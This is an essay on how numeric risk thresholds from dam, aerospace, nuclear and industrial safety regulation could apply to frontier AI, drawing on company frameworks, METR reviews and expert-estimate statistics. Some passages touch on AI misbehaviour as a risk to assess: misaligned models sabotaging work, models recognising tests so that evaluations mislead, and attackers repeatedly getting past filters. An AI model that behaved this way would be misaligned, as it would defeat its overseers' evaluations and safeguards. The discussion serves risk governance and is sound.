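Another criticism is that a team can only estimate the probability of failures it thinks of. Reclamation's Teton Dam failed in 1976 after designers made a late change to the foundation, replacing fractured rock with compacted soil in deep trenches. This put erodible soil directly against open cracks. The bureau says that a team today would look for new ways the dam could fail before accepting such a change. That should help when engineers recognize that a feature is new, but the Teton trenches looked like a familiar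 design, so nobody immediately saw the danger.

Oroville Dam held, but its spillways were damaged and the authorities evacuated more than 180,000 people. Reconstruction cost over $1 billion. The Congressional Research Service's *Dam Safety Overview and the Federal Role* (2019) calls the incident a near failure. Reclamation, which does not own Oroville, concluded that its own method had a gap. Its analysts considered only events that released the reservoir, so they would have excluded a scenario with severe damage but no breach.

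Reclamation now asks its teams to look for "incomplete failure modes", which could cause public disruption or large economic losses without a breach. It wants different teams to produce different lists, so that over time they cover more of what could go wrong. The teams place each failure mode on a four-by-four grid of likelihood against economic cost, but the grid has no numeric guideline.

FERC's *Safety of Water Power Projects and Project Works* (2022) changed the commission's inspection rules. The engineering consultancy Mead & Hunt attributes the accompanying changes in FERC's guidelines to Oroville and to an internal review of the commission's dam safety programme. Independent consultants still inspect dams every five years, but every second inspection is now a comprehensive review that includes a risk analysis and re-examines the original design, the construction history and the ways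 the dam could fail.

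## What frontier AI thresholds specify today

Companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, test what a model can do and promise stronger safeguards once it reaches a certain level of ability. Most have no numeric limit to compare a risk estimate against, whereas dam engineers do.

### Capabilities in place of risks

A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to break into a well-defended company network without human help. A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example of what one might look like: a system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points.

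"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" argues that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. A company can test a model's hacking skill before release, but the risk also depends on how many criminals will use the model, whether its safeguards hold and how fast defenders react. The paper recommends that companies set risk thresholds first, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds to make decisions.

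Companies have largely skipped the first step of defining a risk tolerance, the maximum probability and severity of harm they will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on this step. Thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" without any measurable condition. The scores cover written commitments rather than practice. One of the scorers had helped to design the scheme behind the criteria, but it is easy to check whether a policy contains a number.

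Without a risk threshold, nobody can say whether a capability threshold is set at the right level. Suppose two models are equally good at hacking, but one is available only to a thousand vetted researchers and anyone can download the other. They fall on the same side of any threshold for hacking capability, although the second is far more dangerous.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' definitions for cyberattacks. The table paraphrases five of them. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy shown here.

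| Company | What a model must be able to do to cross the threshold | Figures in the definition |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High" level) | Automate whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful vulnerabilities | None |
| Anthropic (policy version 2.2) | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | None |
| Google | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" | None |
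| Meta (one of three outcomes) | Find and exploit flaws in popular, well-protected software much more cheaply than the black market, or quickly | Flaws that would take expert teams a month or more |
| Magic (one of several tests) | Cut an expert attacker's cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure | At least tenfold |

None of these definitions includes a probability of harm. Google's comes closest to naming a statistic, because expected harm is a mean, but it doesn't say how much expected harm is "severe". Another test, from the small AI company Magic, refers to a "substantial chance" that a talented student with three months and $1 million of computing could break critical infrastructure. It gives figures for the student's time and computing budget but not for the chance of success.

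### How sure a company has to be

Tests can understate what a model can do, so a capability threshold also needs a rule for doubtful cases. In their 2025 frameworks, the three leading companies addressed this with early warnings. OpenAI set "indicative thresholds", test scores suggesting that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Google DeepMind set alert thresholds to flag that a model might reach a critical capability before the next round of tests. Anthropic could keep using its existing safeguards only if it concluded that a model was sufficiently far below a threshold. None of the three attached a probability to "may", "might" or "sufficiently".

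Companies have sometimes chosen caution when unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction. Two months later, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that it was. These decisions resemble a rule based on an upper percentile because they depend on the highest ability the evidence allows, but "rule out" doesn't specify which percentile to use.

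The missing confidence level matters when two assessors disagree. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for models that speed up AI research. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's models had crossed this threshold by 15 July, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk was low. Suppose a reviewer puts the chance of a crossing at 30%. The model counts as below the threshold if the company must act only when a crossing is more likely than not, but as over it if the company must act unless it can rule a crossing out.

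What a company must do if it cannot provide enough assurance also matters. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has criticised the third version of Anthropic's policy for abandoning the company's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally in that case. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Without such a commitment, a stricter confidence level would change what the company publishes but might not affect which models it releases.

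### A best guess without the required confidence

Anthropic now publishes reports that assess risk directly, but it rates the risk in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) reported a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", though it noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low".

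The argument for that rating expresses probabilities in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely". Its supporting evidence includes Anthropic's experience with earlier models, which it says makes such misalignment "unlikely", and experiments with deliberately bad training, which it says make it "somewhat unlikely". If the models are misaligned in this way, the report considers catastrophic harm "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

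Ordinary readings of these words can produce very different probabilities. If "very unlikely" means 5% and mitigation works 60% of the time, the chance of unnoticed misalignment without effective mitigation is 2%. If "very unlikely" means 1 in 1,000, the chance is 0.04%, which is 50 times lower. (A catastrophe would be less likely than either figure, because a misaligned model would also have to be capable of causing one and attempt to.) Several moderately reassuring claims combine into a very reassuring one only if they are at least partly independent. If a model can recognise tests, for example, its good results in earlier tests and in the latest one may be misleading for the same reason.

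In its reviews, METR judges how large the risk probably is separately from whether the evidence is strong enough to establish that. A single rating combines the two judgments. METR (2026) agreed in March that the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it found several of the supporting claims weak.

Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. In May, METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated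 any key field.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess, like Anthropic's, was that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. Yet they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They based their agreement mainly on the models' limited capabilities, rather than on safeguards or alignment training, and that reason will weaken as models improve.

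A reviewer can truthfully report that the risk is probably low and that the evidence doesn't establish compliance with a numeric limit. Suppose the limit on the yearly probability of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000. The reviewer is 90% sure that the probability is 1 in 10,000, but thinks there is a 10% chance that the models are misaligned and the probability is 1 in 50. The most likely value meets the limit, but the mean, about 1 in 480, exceeds it.

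Jurkovic and colleagues described their October review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers didn't change any conclusions. The narrow access weakens their agreement that the risk was low more than it weakens their criticism, because they had the whole argument they were criticising. They also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, which led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

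### What the law asks for

Governments have mostly left these choices to the companies. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. They can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025).

A developer that signs the Code's safety chapter must define measurable risk tiers, based on the model's capabilities, for each of the main systemic risks. At least one tier must be one the model has not reached. The developer may also include risk estimates in the definitions. It must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why that method keeps the risk acceptable.

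The Code also requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of each harm. They can express the result as a probability distribution, a word such as "moderate", or a cell in a likelihood-and-impact grid. A signatory could therefore comply without giving a numeric probability.

The Code's most distinctive requirement is a safety margin that allows for later improvements in the model's abilities, tests that failed to reveal everything the model can do, and people getting around the safeguards. NASA's proposed margin for unknown and underappreciated accidents has a similar purpose, but the organisation that sets the limit must justify that margin, whereas under the Code the developer chooses the tiers, decides what is acceptable and sizes the margin. The EU's AI Office can question these choices, but the Code gives it no figure to judge them by.

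California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their own frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. Stelling and colleagues observe that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. It is easier to show that a company broke a promise to keep a probability below 1 in 10,000 than a promise to keep risk "acceptable". The law may therefore discourage developers from committing to precise numeric limits.

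At the federal level, the United States relies on voluntary promises. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump that, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The White House added dates in December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

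| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Bring in minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent board members to check that it is complying |

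None of these commitments includes a probability of harm, a limit on that probability, or a confidence level. The January standards could in principle include all three, but they are standards for controls. An auditor might confirm that a company monitors its models around the clock without learning how likely the monitoring is to miss something. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

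### Attempts to calculate the risk

Researchers have started to develop the calculations a risk threshold would require, mostly for cyberattacks, which are frequent enough to provide some data. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in one month of 2025, and a Chinese state-sponsored campaign later that year in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work.

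One proposal uses Bayesian networks, diagrams in which each node is an uncertain fact and each arrow shows how one fact changes the probability of another. The inputs are test scores, attempts by experts to misuse the model, and evidence about attackers and defenders. The case study is phishing, in which attackers trick people into handing over passwords or opening harmful files.

An example with invented figures shows how a network works. Suppose analysts think there is a 70% chance that a model can write convincing personal messages without human help. If it can, 12% of recipients click on the link, compared with 4% if it can't. The company's defences stop nine out of ten attacks in which a recipient clicks.

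probability of a break-in per message = 0.1 × (0.7 × 0.12 + 0.3 × 0.04) = 0.96%

The analysts then run a test that a capable model passes 90% of the time and an incapable one 20% of the time. The model passes, so the chance that it is capable rises to 91% and the estimated probability of a break-in rises to 1.13%. If the limit is 1%, the model met it before the test and exceeds it afterwards, although only the evidence has changed. Before the test, the mean estimate was below the limit even though there was a 70% chance that the true probability was 1.2%.

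Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative but do not propose a definitive one. They offer the network as a way to connect test results to risk. Since there is no limit yet for the network's output to meet, there is no need to choose which statistic of that output to compare with a limit.

SaferAI, which scored the company frameworks, published nine quantitative models of AI-enabled cyberattacks in December 2025. Each splits an attack into steps and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do. In a Delphi study, experts estimated these effects for AI models with given scores on two hacking benchmarks, saw the group's answers and reasons, and then revised their own estimates. The researchers also collected estimates from language models playing the role of experts. A simulation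 combined the results into a distribution of harm.

The output of SaferAI's models can support a statement such as "there is an X% probability of more than Y dollars of damage in a year", which is the form a risk threshold needs. SaferAI hopes policymakers will use such results to set thresholds, so here, too, there is no set limit to compare the results with.

These calculations can easily produce very wide ranges. If the damage is the product of four independent factors, each lognormal with an error factor of 3, the product has an error factor of 9, and its 95th percentile is 81 times its 5th. If the experts are overconfident to the usual degree, each error factor should be about 15, and the product's is over 200. A regulator could then reach almost any verdict by choosing a different summary of the same distribution.

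Little established practice exists to settle such choices. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that most AI risk standards predate frontier AI and address narrower systems. It finds unresolved problems at every stage it reviews, from setting risk criteria to estimating likelihood and deciding which risks to accept.

### Whether the probabilities mean anything

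In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) doubt that more data or better elicitation would be enough. They compare frontier AI with medicine. A regulator who worries that a new drug will damage the liver knows what liver damage is, how doctors detect it and what it costs, but not how often the drug causes it. With frontier AI, analysts cannot even list the harms. Probability theory assigns numbers to events that someone can describe and tell apart, so if the list has unknown gaps, a probability for "any catastrophe" loses much of its meaning.

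This is an extreme form of the completeness uncertainty that nuclear regulators describe. Carpenter and colleagues add that people tend to assume the worst event they have seen is the worst that can happen, so a record without serious events makes them complacent.

One proposal for improving the list of possible catastrophes is to have one group write detailed scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. The American government already asks insurers to do part of this for terrorism. In 2024 they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta on a Tuesday morning. The scenario specified the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction.

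The simplest version of the calculation multiplies each scenario's probability by its loss and adds the results. In an invented example, underwriters might give one AI scenario a yearly probability of 1 in 500 and a loss of $200 billion, and another a yearly probability of 1 in 2,000 and a loss of $1 trillion. The expected losses are $400 million and $500 million a year, or $900 million in total. An analyst who relied only on past catastrophes of these kinds would have put the total at zero. The method can also lower estimates, because a frightening but vague idea may look much less likely once someone has to write down every step.

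Carpenter and colleagues concede that their method cannot remove the deeper ambiguity. The total covers only the scenarios on the list, and analysts can't tell from a growing list how much is still missing. The underwriters would also have no claims history for AI catastrophes, so their figures could vary as much as those of the teams that analysed the same ammonia plant. The objection is therefore strongest against a limit on all catastrophic risk from a model, and weaker against a limit on one described scenario, such as a phishing attack that shuts down a hospital, because analysts can at least agree on what they are estimating.

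Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without an explicit risk tolerance still sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards. If it releases a model with a filter that blocks 99% of dangerous requests, it has accepted the risk from the other 1%, whether or not anyone has estimated it.

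## Each convention applied to a frontier AI risk threshold

A regulator who wanted a numeric limit on the risk from frontier AI could borrow from any of the regimes in this table.

| Regime | Quantity limited | Compliance statistic | Stated confidence level | Where caution enters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA, crewed flight | Probability of losing the crew on a mission | Mean | None for the mission as a whole | Fault tolerance and flight tests; a proposed margin for missing accidents |
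| FAA, aircraft systems | Average probability of each failure condition per flight hour | Unspecified point estimate | None, except 95% for material strength | No single failure may cause a catastrophe |
| Britain, workplaces and nuclear plants | Yearly risk of death; frequency of accidents with many deaths | Cautious best estimate | None | Pessimistic inputs; the duty to keep reducing risk |
| Netherlands, hazardous sites | Yearly probability of death at a given place | Output of a prescribed calculation | None | Inputs fixed by the state, some cautious and some not |
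| Norway, offshore platforms | Yearly probability of losing a main safety function | Unspecified, with a rating of knowledge | None | More distance from the limit when knowledge is poorer |
| IEC 61508, safety systems | Failure probability of a safety function | Result calculated from upper limits on failure rates | 70% for inputs; over 90% for the result under Route 2H | Input data; required backups |
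| European railways | Dangerous failures per hour | Unspecified | None | Design rules; an independent assessor |
| US dams | Yearly probability of failure; expected deaths | Best estimate close to a mean, usually shown with its range | None, but Reclamation rates its confidence | More investigation when confidence is low |

The only stated confidence levels are for materials and equipment, which engineers can test in large numbers.

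### What each convention needs

Calculating a confidence limit requires a count of failures. AI developers can count how often a filter misses a dangerous request, but they have no such count for catastrophes. NASA's proposed margin and the FAA's estimates for new rockets require a reference class, meaning past systems similar enough to learn from. Earlier AI models can serve as a reference class for safeguard failures, but developers cannot use them to estimate how much catastrophic risk an analysis tends to miss, because that requires a record of catastrophes to compare with the predictions.

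Calculating either the mean or an upper percentile of a PRA requires a nearly complete list of accidents, which is more realistic for one type of harm than for AI risk as a whole. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) tried to derive common thresholds for three areas. For cyberattacks, they could calculate expected harm, though they chose most of the input values themselves. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support a number. For AI that automates AI research, they did not model harm and based the threshold on the speed of AI progress.

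A cautious best estimate and a rating of knowledge both depend on judgement, so they need an independent analyst who can challenge them. A prescribed calculation needs an authority that can write and correct the rules.

All the conventions work better alongside a duty that still applies if the number is wrong. Britain has ALARP, and the FAA has its rule against single failures. NASA's equivalent of ALARP is "as safe as reasonably practicable". Dezfuli and colleagues explain that it applies however safe a spacecraft already is, because accepting a risk that would be easy to reduce is ethically problematic.

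### Five experts and one limit

Suppose a regulator sets a limit of 10⁻³, or 1 in 1,000, on the yearly probability that one company's models enable a cyberattack causing $100 billion of damage. Five equally qualified experts estimate that probability at 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁴, 10⁻³ and 10⁻². The median is 10⁻⁴, which passes, and the mean is 2.2 × 10⁻³, which fails. Without the highest estimate, the mean is 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, which passes. These figures are invented, and the verdicts in the table are inferences from how each rule works in its own industry.

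| Convention | What the regulator compares | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10⁻⁴ with 10⁻³ | Pass |
| Mean (NASA) | 2.2 × 10⁻³ with 10⁻³ | Fail |
| 95th percentile | 10⁻² with 10⁻³ | Fail |
| Aircraft certification | 2.2 × 10⁻³ with 3 × 10⁻³, since the FAA accepts up to three times the limit | Pass, if no single failure can cause the catastrophe |
| Cautious best estimate (Britain) | Perhaps 3 × 10⁻⁴ with 10⁻³ | Probably pass, with a duty to reduce the risk further |
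| Prescribed calculation (Netherlands) | 6 × 10⁻⁴ with 10⁻³, under the rulebook described below | Pass |
| Rating of knowledge (Norway) | Any estimate, resting on weak knowledge | Fail |
| Confidence limits on inputs (IEC 61508) | Safeguard failure rates only | No verdict on the catastrophe |
| Margin for missing accidents | 2.2 × 10⁻³ with 2 × 10⁻⁴, if missing risk is four times modelled risk | Fail |
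| Confidence rating (US dams) | 2.2 × 10⁻³ with 10⁻³, at low confidence | Investigate, with temporary protection |

European railway law would add nothing to this list, because it does not specify which statistic to use and relies on design rules that AI developers do not have.

Real surveys show the same gap between median and mean. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, so a 10% limit would have been met using the median but not the mean.

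A real panel's estimates might also exceed the limit under any statistic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, reports a probability of catastrophic harm within five years of at least 10% for 18 of 24 types of AI risk, assuming business as usual. A 10% probability over five years is about 2% a year, or 20 times the limit in the example, although the study's estimates cover every AI system in the world and the example's limit covers one company.

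Published work on AI often doesn't specify which statistic, such as the mean or the median, to compare with a risk threshold. Stelling and colleagues' strictest criterion for risk tolerance requires a numeric severity and probability, but a company could meet it without saying which estimate of the probability to use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which a system is acceptable because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below the threshold of 0.25. If 0.18 is a median, the mean could easily be above 0.25.

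### The mean and the highest expert

*The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard* argues that the mean is always the best choice when a decision about earthquake risk needs a single number. The same reasoning applies to AI if the regulator cares about expected harm. The objection is that the expert with the highest estimate accounts for 90% of the mean in the example. Lowering that expert's weight from 20% to 7% would bring the mean under the limit, so the mean exceeds the limit only if the regulator gives the highest estimate more than about a 7% chance of being right.

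One way to lower the mean is to give outliers less weight. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) quotes US nuclear guidance that an outlier on a panel of five might get a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5 if the aim is to represent the whole expert community. That would reduce the mean to 3.7 × 10⁻⁴. This is a sensible way to describe what a profession believes, but a regulator wants to know how likely the catastrophe is, and the outlier may be right.

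A better response is to find out why the experts disagree. In the 1980s, two groups studied earthquake hazard at the same nuclear sites in the eastern United States. According to the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, the groups ranked the sites in about the same order, but their mean estimates for particular sites differed by orders of magnitude. The higher means came partly from averaging opinions that spanned several orders of magnitude, which gives the largest numbers the most weight. Researchers traced the disagreement to how each group had questioned its experts. Once they accounted for this, the estimates differed only by small factors.

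Regulators can also give more weight to experts who do better on test questions. Cooke and Goossens review 45 panels, most of which asked experts for a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile on questions whose true answers the analysts knew or would learn. About 90% of the true answers should fall between an expert's 5th and 95th percentiles. Experts whose ranges miss much more than 10% of the answers get little or no weight. For AI, the test questions might concern next quarter's benchmark scores or the number of AI-assisted break-ins that companies report. Skill at such questions may not carry over to estimating the risk of catastrophes, and Cooke and Goossens advise against this kind of weighting if no relevant test questions exist.

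The result also depends on how the estimates are combined. Averaging the logarithms of the five estimates gives 10⁻⁴, the same as the median. Fitting a lognormal distribution with the same spread and capping probabilities at 1 gives a mean of 9 × 10⁻³, four times the simple average, because the curve extends well beyond the highest expert estimate. A rule that requires a "mean" without specifying how to pool opinions allows either of these results or the simple average.

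A regulator may also have reason to be stricter than the mean. The National Research Council's *Treatment of Uncertainty* accepts deciding on the mean alone if the estimate won't change during the project's life. If new information could change the estimate, the regulator should consider that possibility too, because rebuilding a plant after the estimate rises costs far more than a fall in the estimate saves.

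Estimates of AI risk change quickly. In tests that Anterola and colleagues cite, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, completed an average of 11 steps of a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Claude Opus 4.6, released three months later, averaged 16, and Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, finished the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts. If the estimated risk rises, a company can restrict access to a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall weights that people have downloaded. A mean risk estimate just under the limit would therefore be a better argument for a revocable release than for publishing the weights.

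### Upper percentiles

A percentile rule gives a company a reason to narrow the range of estimates, but a narrow range can also come from choosing experts who share the same assumptions. The result also doesn't depend on how high the estimates above the chosen percentile are. In the example, the 75th percentile is 10⁻³, exactly at the limit, and would stay there if the highest estimate were 10% instead of 1%. The mean would rise from 2.2 × 10⁻³ to 2 × 10⁻².

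The National Research Council raises the deeper objection that analysts can often classify the same uncertainty as either chance or ignorance, and the choice changes every percentile, including the median, but not the mean. Suppose analysts think there is an 8% chance that a capable hostile group is trying to cause a catastrophe. The yearly probability of a catastrophe is 1% if such a group exists and zero otherwise.

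| How analysts treat the hostile group (invented figures) | Mean | 95th percentile | Verdict at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| As chance: a group is active in 8% of years | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | Pass |
| As ignorance: a group either exists or does not | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | Fail |

Both descriptions are defensible. A regulator could specify in advance which uncertainties count as ignorance and which as chance, and this may be feasible for a familiar kind of attack. For AI catastrophes in general, the regulator would probably have to make a new ruling for each analysis, and a company would have an incentive to classify as much of the uncertainty as possible as chance.

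### A cautious best estimate with a duty to do more

An analyst following British practice might start from the middle expert's 10⁻⁴ and triple it for caution. Another could reasonably start from 10⁻³. This flexibility is useful when the evidence comes in many forms, but an outsider would struggle to show that either analyst had broken a rule. With experts this far apart, HSE's approach would be to assume the attack happens and ask what would limit the damage.

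The ALARP duty makes the exact estimate less important. Suppose a new monitoring system would halve the risk of the $100 billion attack. The table uses a disproportion factor of 3, as in the earlier British example.

| Estimate the company uses | Expected loss the system prevents per year | Most the company must spend per year |
|---|---|---|
| Median, 10⁻⁴ | $5 million | $15 million |
| Mean without the highest expert, 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | $14 million | $42 million |
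| Mean, 2.2 × 10⁻³ | $111 million | $333 million |

A system costing $10 million a year is compulsory whichever of these estimates is right. The dispute about statistics affects only whether the company must install systems costing between $15 million and $333 million, not whether it may release the model. This is the strongest reason to include such a duty in any AI rule. One objection is that most British cases are settled by established good practice, without a calculation, and the AI industry has little such practice. A regulator could begin with measures that at least one leading developer already uses and require the others to adopt them or show that the cost is grossly disproportionate.

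### A prescribed calculation

Under a Dutch-style rule, the five experts would argue about the rulebook instead of the company. Suppose the rulebook assumes 20 serious attempts a year to misuse any widely available model, a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model with a certain hacking score can complete an attempt, and safeguards that miss 3% of attempts. The yearly probability is then 20 × 0.001 × 0.03, or 6 × 10⁻⁴, and every company whose model has that score passes.

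A shared measurement procedure is attractive mainly because it makes results comparable. Anterola and colleagues want one so that outsiders can compare companies and no company gains by testing less thoroughly. They would fix the amount of computing used in the simulated network attack, because models do better with more computing and the improvement has not levelled off. A company free to choose the amount could test with little computing and report a low score.

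Their cyber model also illustrates the risk of a shared error. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their central assumptions imply that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $67 billion a year in expected harm. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, a company would have to cut the model's exposure to 1.5% of what public access allows. That limit would be about 7.5% if cybercrime actually costs $100 billion a year, and about 0.75% if it costs $1 trillion. If a rulebook fixed the cost at $500 billion, any error in that figure would throw off every company's limit by the same factor.

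Anterola and colleagues present these numbers as illustrative, and their proposed trigger for extra safeguards does not depend on them. The Dutch experience also suggests setting a date for revising the inputs before companies build their plans around them. For AI, the inputs would need revising far more often than every five years, the interval the Dutch government once planned.

### Confidence limits on what developers can measure

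Safeguards are the part of frontier AI most like the valves and sensors of IEC 61508. Suppose the middle expert's estimate of 10⁻⁴ assumes that a filter misses no more than 1% of dangerous requests, and that testers get past the filter in 2 of 500 attempts. The observed miss rate is 0.4%, with an upper confidence limit of 0.7% at 70% confidence and 1.1% at 90%. The test therefore supports the expert's assumption at 70% confidence but not quite at 90%. It doesn't address the other experts' reasons for disagreeing, so it cannot settle whether the company meets the limit on catastrophes.

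Unlike a valve, a filter faces attackers who can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently has a 0.4% chance of success, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. A limit for a safeguard should therefore apply to a determined attacker's whole campaign and account for the chance that the company detects it and closes the account.

Anterola and colleagues propose a confidence bound for a dangerous ability rather than a safeguard. They would use the exact Clopper–Pearson method to compute a confidence interval for a model's rate of completing the network attack, and require extra safeguards if the lower bound is above zero. They use a bound so that the result does not "turn on a single noisy draw". But the lower bound is above zero exactly when the model has succeeded at least once, at any confidence level and after any number of attempts, so one lucky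 run would still trigger the requirement.

It also treats a model as safe until a test shows otherwise. A model with a true success rate of 10% has a 35% chance of failing all ten attempts. After ten failures, the 95% upper limit on its success rate is still 26%. A regulator that wanted to put the burden of proof on the company could require that upper limit to be below 5%, which takes 59 attempts without a success. Anterola and colleagues prefer a threshold of zero because any other value would need defending. That is a fair point, but a company could meet the zero threshold by luck in a short test.

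### A margin for scenarios nobody has listed

If missing risk were four times modelled risk, as NASA researchers suggest for a programme like the early Shuttle, a limit of 10⁻³ would leave 2 × 10⁻⁴ for modelled risk. The middle expert's estimate would pass, but the mean would fail even with the highest expert excluded. If missing risk and modelled risk were equal, the mean without the highest expert would pass.

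AI has no accident record from which to calculate the ratio. Some of the experts may also have already raised their estimates to allow for scenarios they cannot describe, so adding a margin could count the same risk twice. A regulator could avoid this by asking each expert to estimate the risk from only a defined list of scenarios, then adding the margin.

Any ratio chosen without data is arbitrary, but leaving out the margin has the same effect as choosing a ratio of zero. Ziosi and colleagues find that AI companies often leave out the safety margins that regulatory documents require. A regulator could start with a ratio from other new technologies and revise it by tracking unexpected incidents. For example, it should raise the ratio if most serious AI incidents turn out to involve scenarios that no company had listed.

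### A rating that leads to investigation

Norway's industry rule would stop the company in the example, because opinions that span four orders of magnitude count as weak knowledge. The Bureau of Reclamation would look for a study that could change the decision. Suppose most of the disagreement is about whether the model can control an intrusion for weeks without human help. Suppose also that there is a 25% chance that it can, and that the yearly probability of catastrophe is 8 × 10⁻³ if it can and 3 × 10⁻⁴ if it can't. The mean is then 2.2 × 10⁻³, the same as in the original example. A test that settles the question would have a 75% chance of lowering the estimate to 3 × 10⁻⁴, well under the limit.

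This approach uses the disagreement to direct money to the question that matters most. It needs an interim rule, or a company can release a model before the study is finished. Reclamation lowers the reservoir while it studies a dam, and an AI regulator could similarly limit access to vetted users. AI studies may also be out of date within months, because models change much faster than dams. Tests would have to address abilities that matter for several generations of models, such as working unsupervised for long periods, and the company would have to repeat them for each generation.

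### Combining a mean with a cap

A regulator could limit the mean rate to 10⁻³ and also allow no more than a 5% probability that the true rate is 10⁻² or higher. This rule is adapted from the other industries and is not a published proposal for AI. The probability cap adds a constraint only if it is below 10%, because a more than 10% chance of a rate of 10⁻² or higher would by itself push the mean over 10⁻³.

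| Beliefs about the yearly probability (invented) | Mean | Chance of 10⁻² or more | Limit on the mean | 5% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five experts with equal weights | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 20% | Fail | Fail |
| Highest expert has a weight of 6% | 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 6% | Pass | Fail |
| Highest expert has a weight of 1% | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1% | Pass | Pass |
| 4% chance of 10⁻¹, otherwise 10⁻⁴ | 4.1 × 10⁻³ | 4% | Fail | Pass |

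The last row fails the limit on the mean because it includes a small chance of an enormous risk, but it passes the cap. The second row fails the cap even though its expected harm is tolerable, because there is a 6% chance that the regulator has approved something ten times too dangerous. That chance should matter separately only if the regulator minds being badly wrong more than the expected harm implies. The cap also has the same weakness as percentiles, since analysts can change the result by relabelling ignorance as chance.

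American law already has a two-part rule for buried nuclear waste, though its second part concerns the size of the harm. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Containment requirements* limit radioactive releases over 10,000 years. The chance of exceeding a set quantity must be less than 1 in 10, and the chance of exceeding ten times that quantity must be less than 1 in 1,000. As in the Dutch values for group risk, ten times the harm must be a hundred times less likely.

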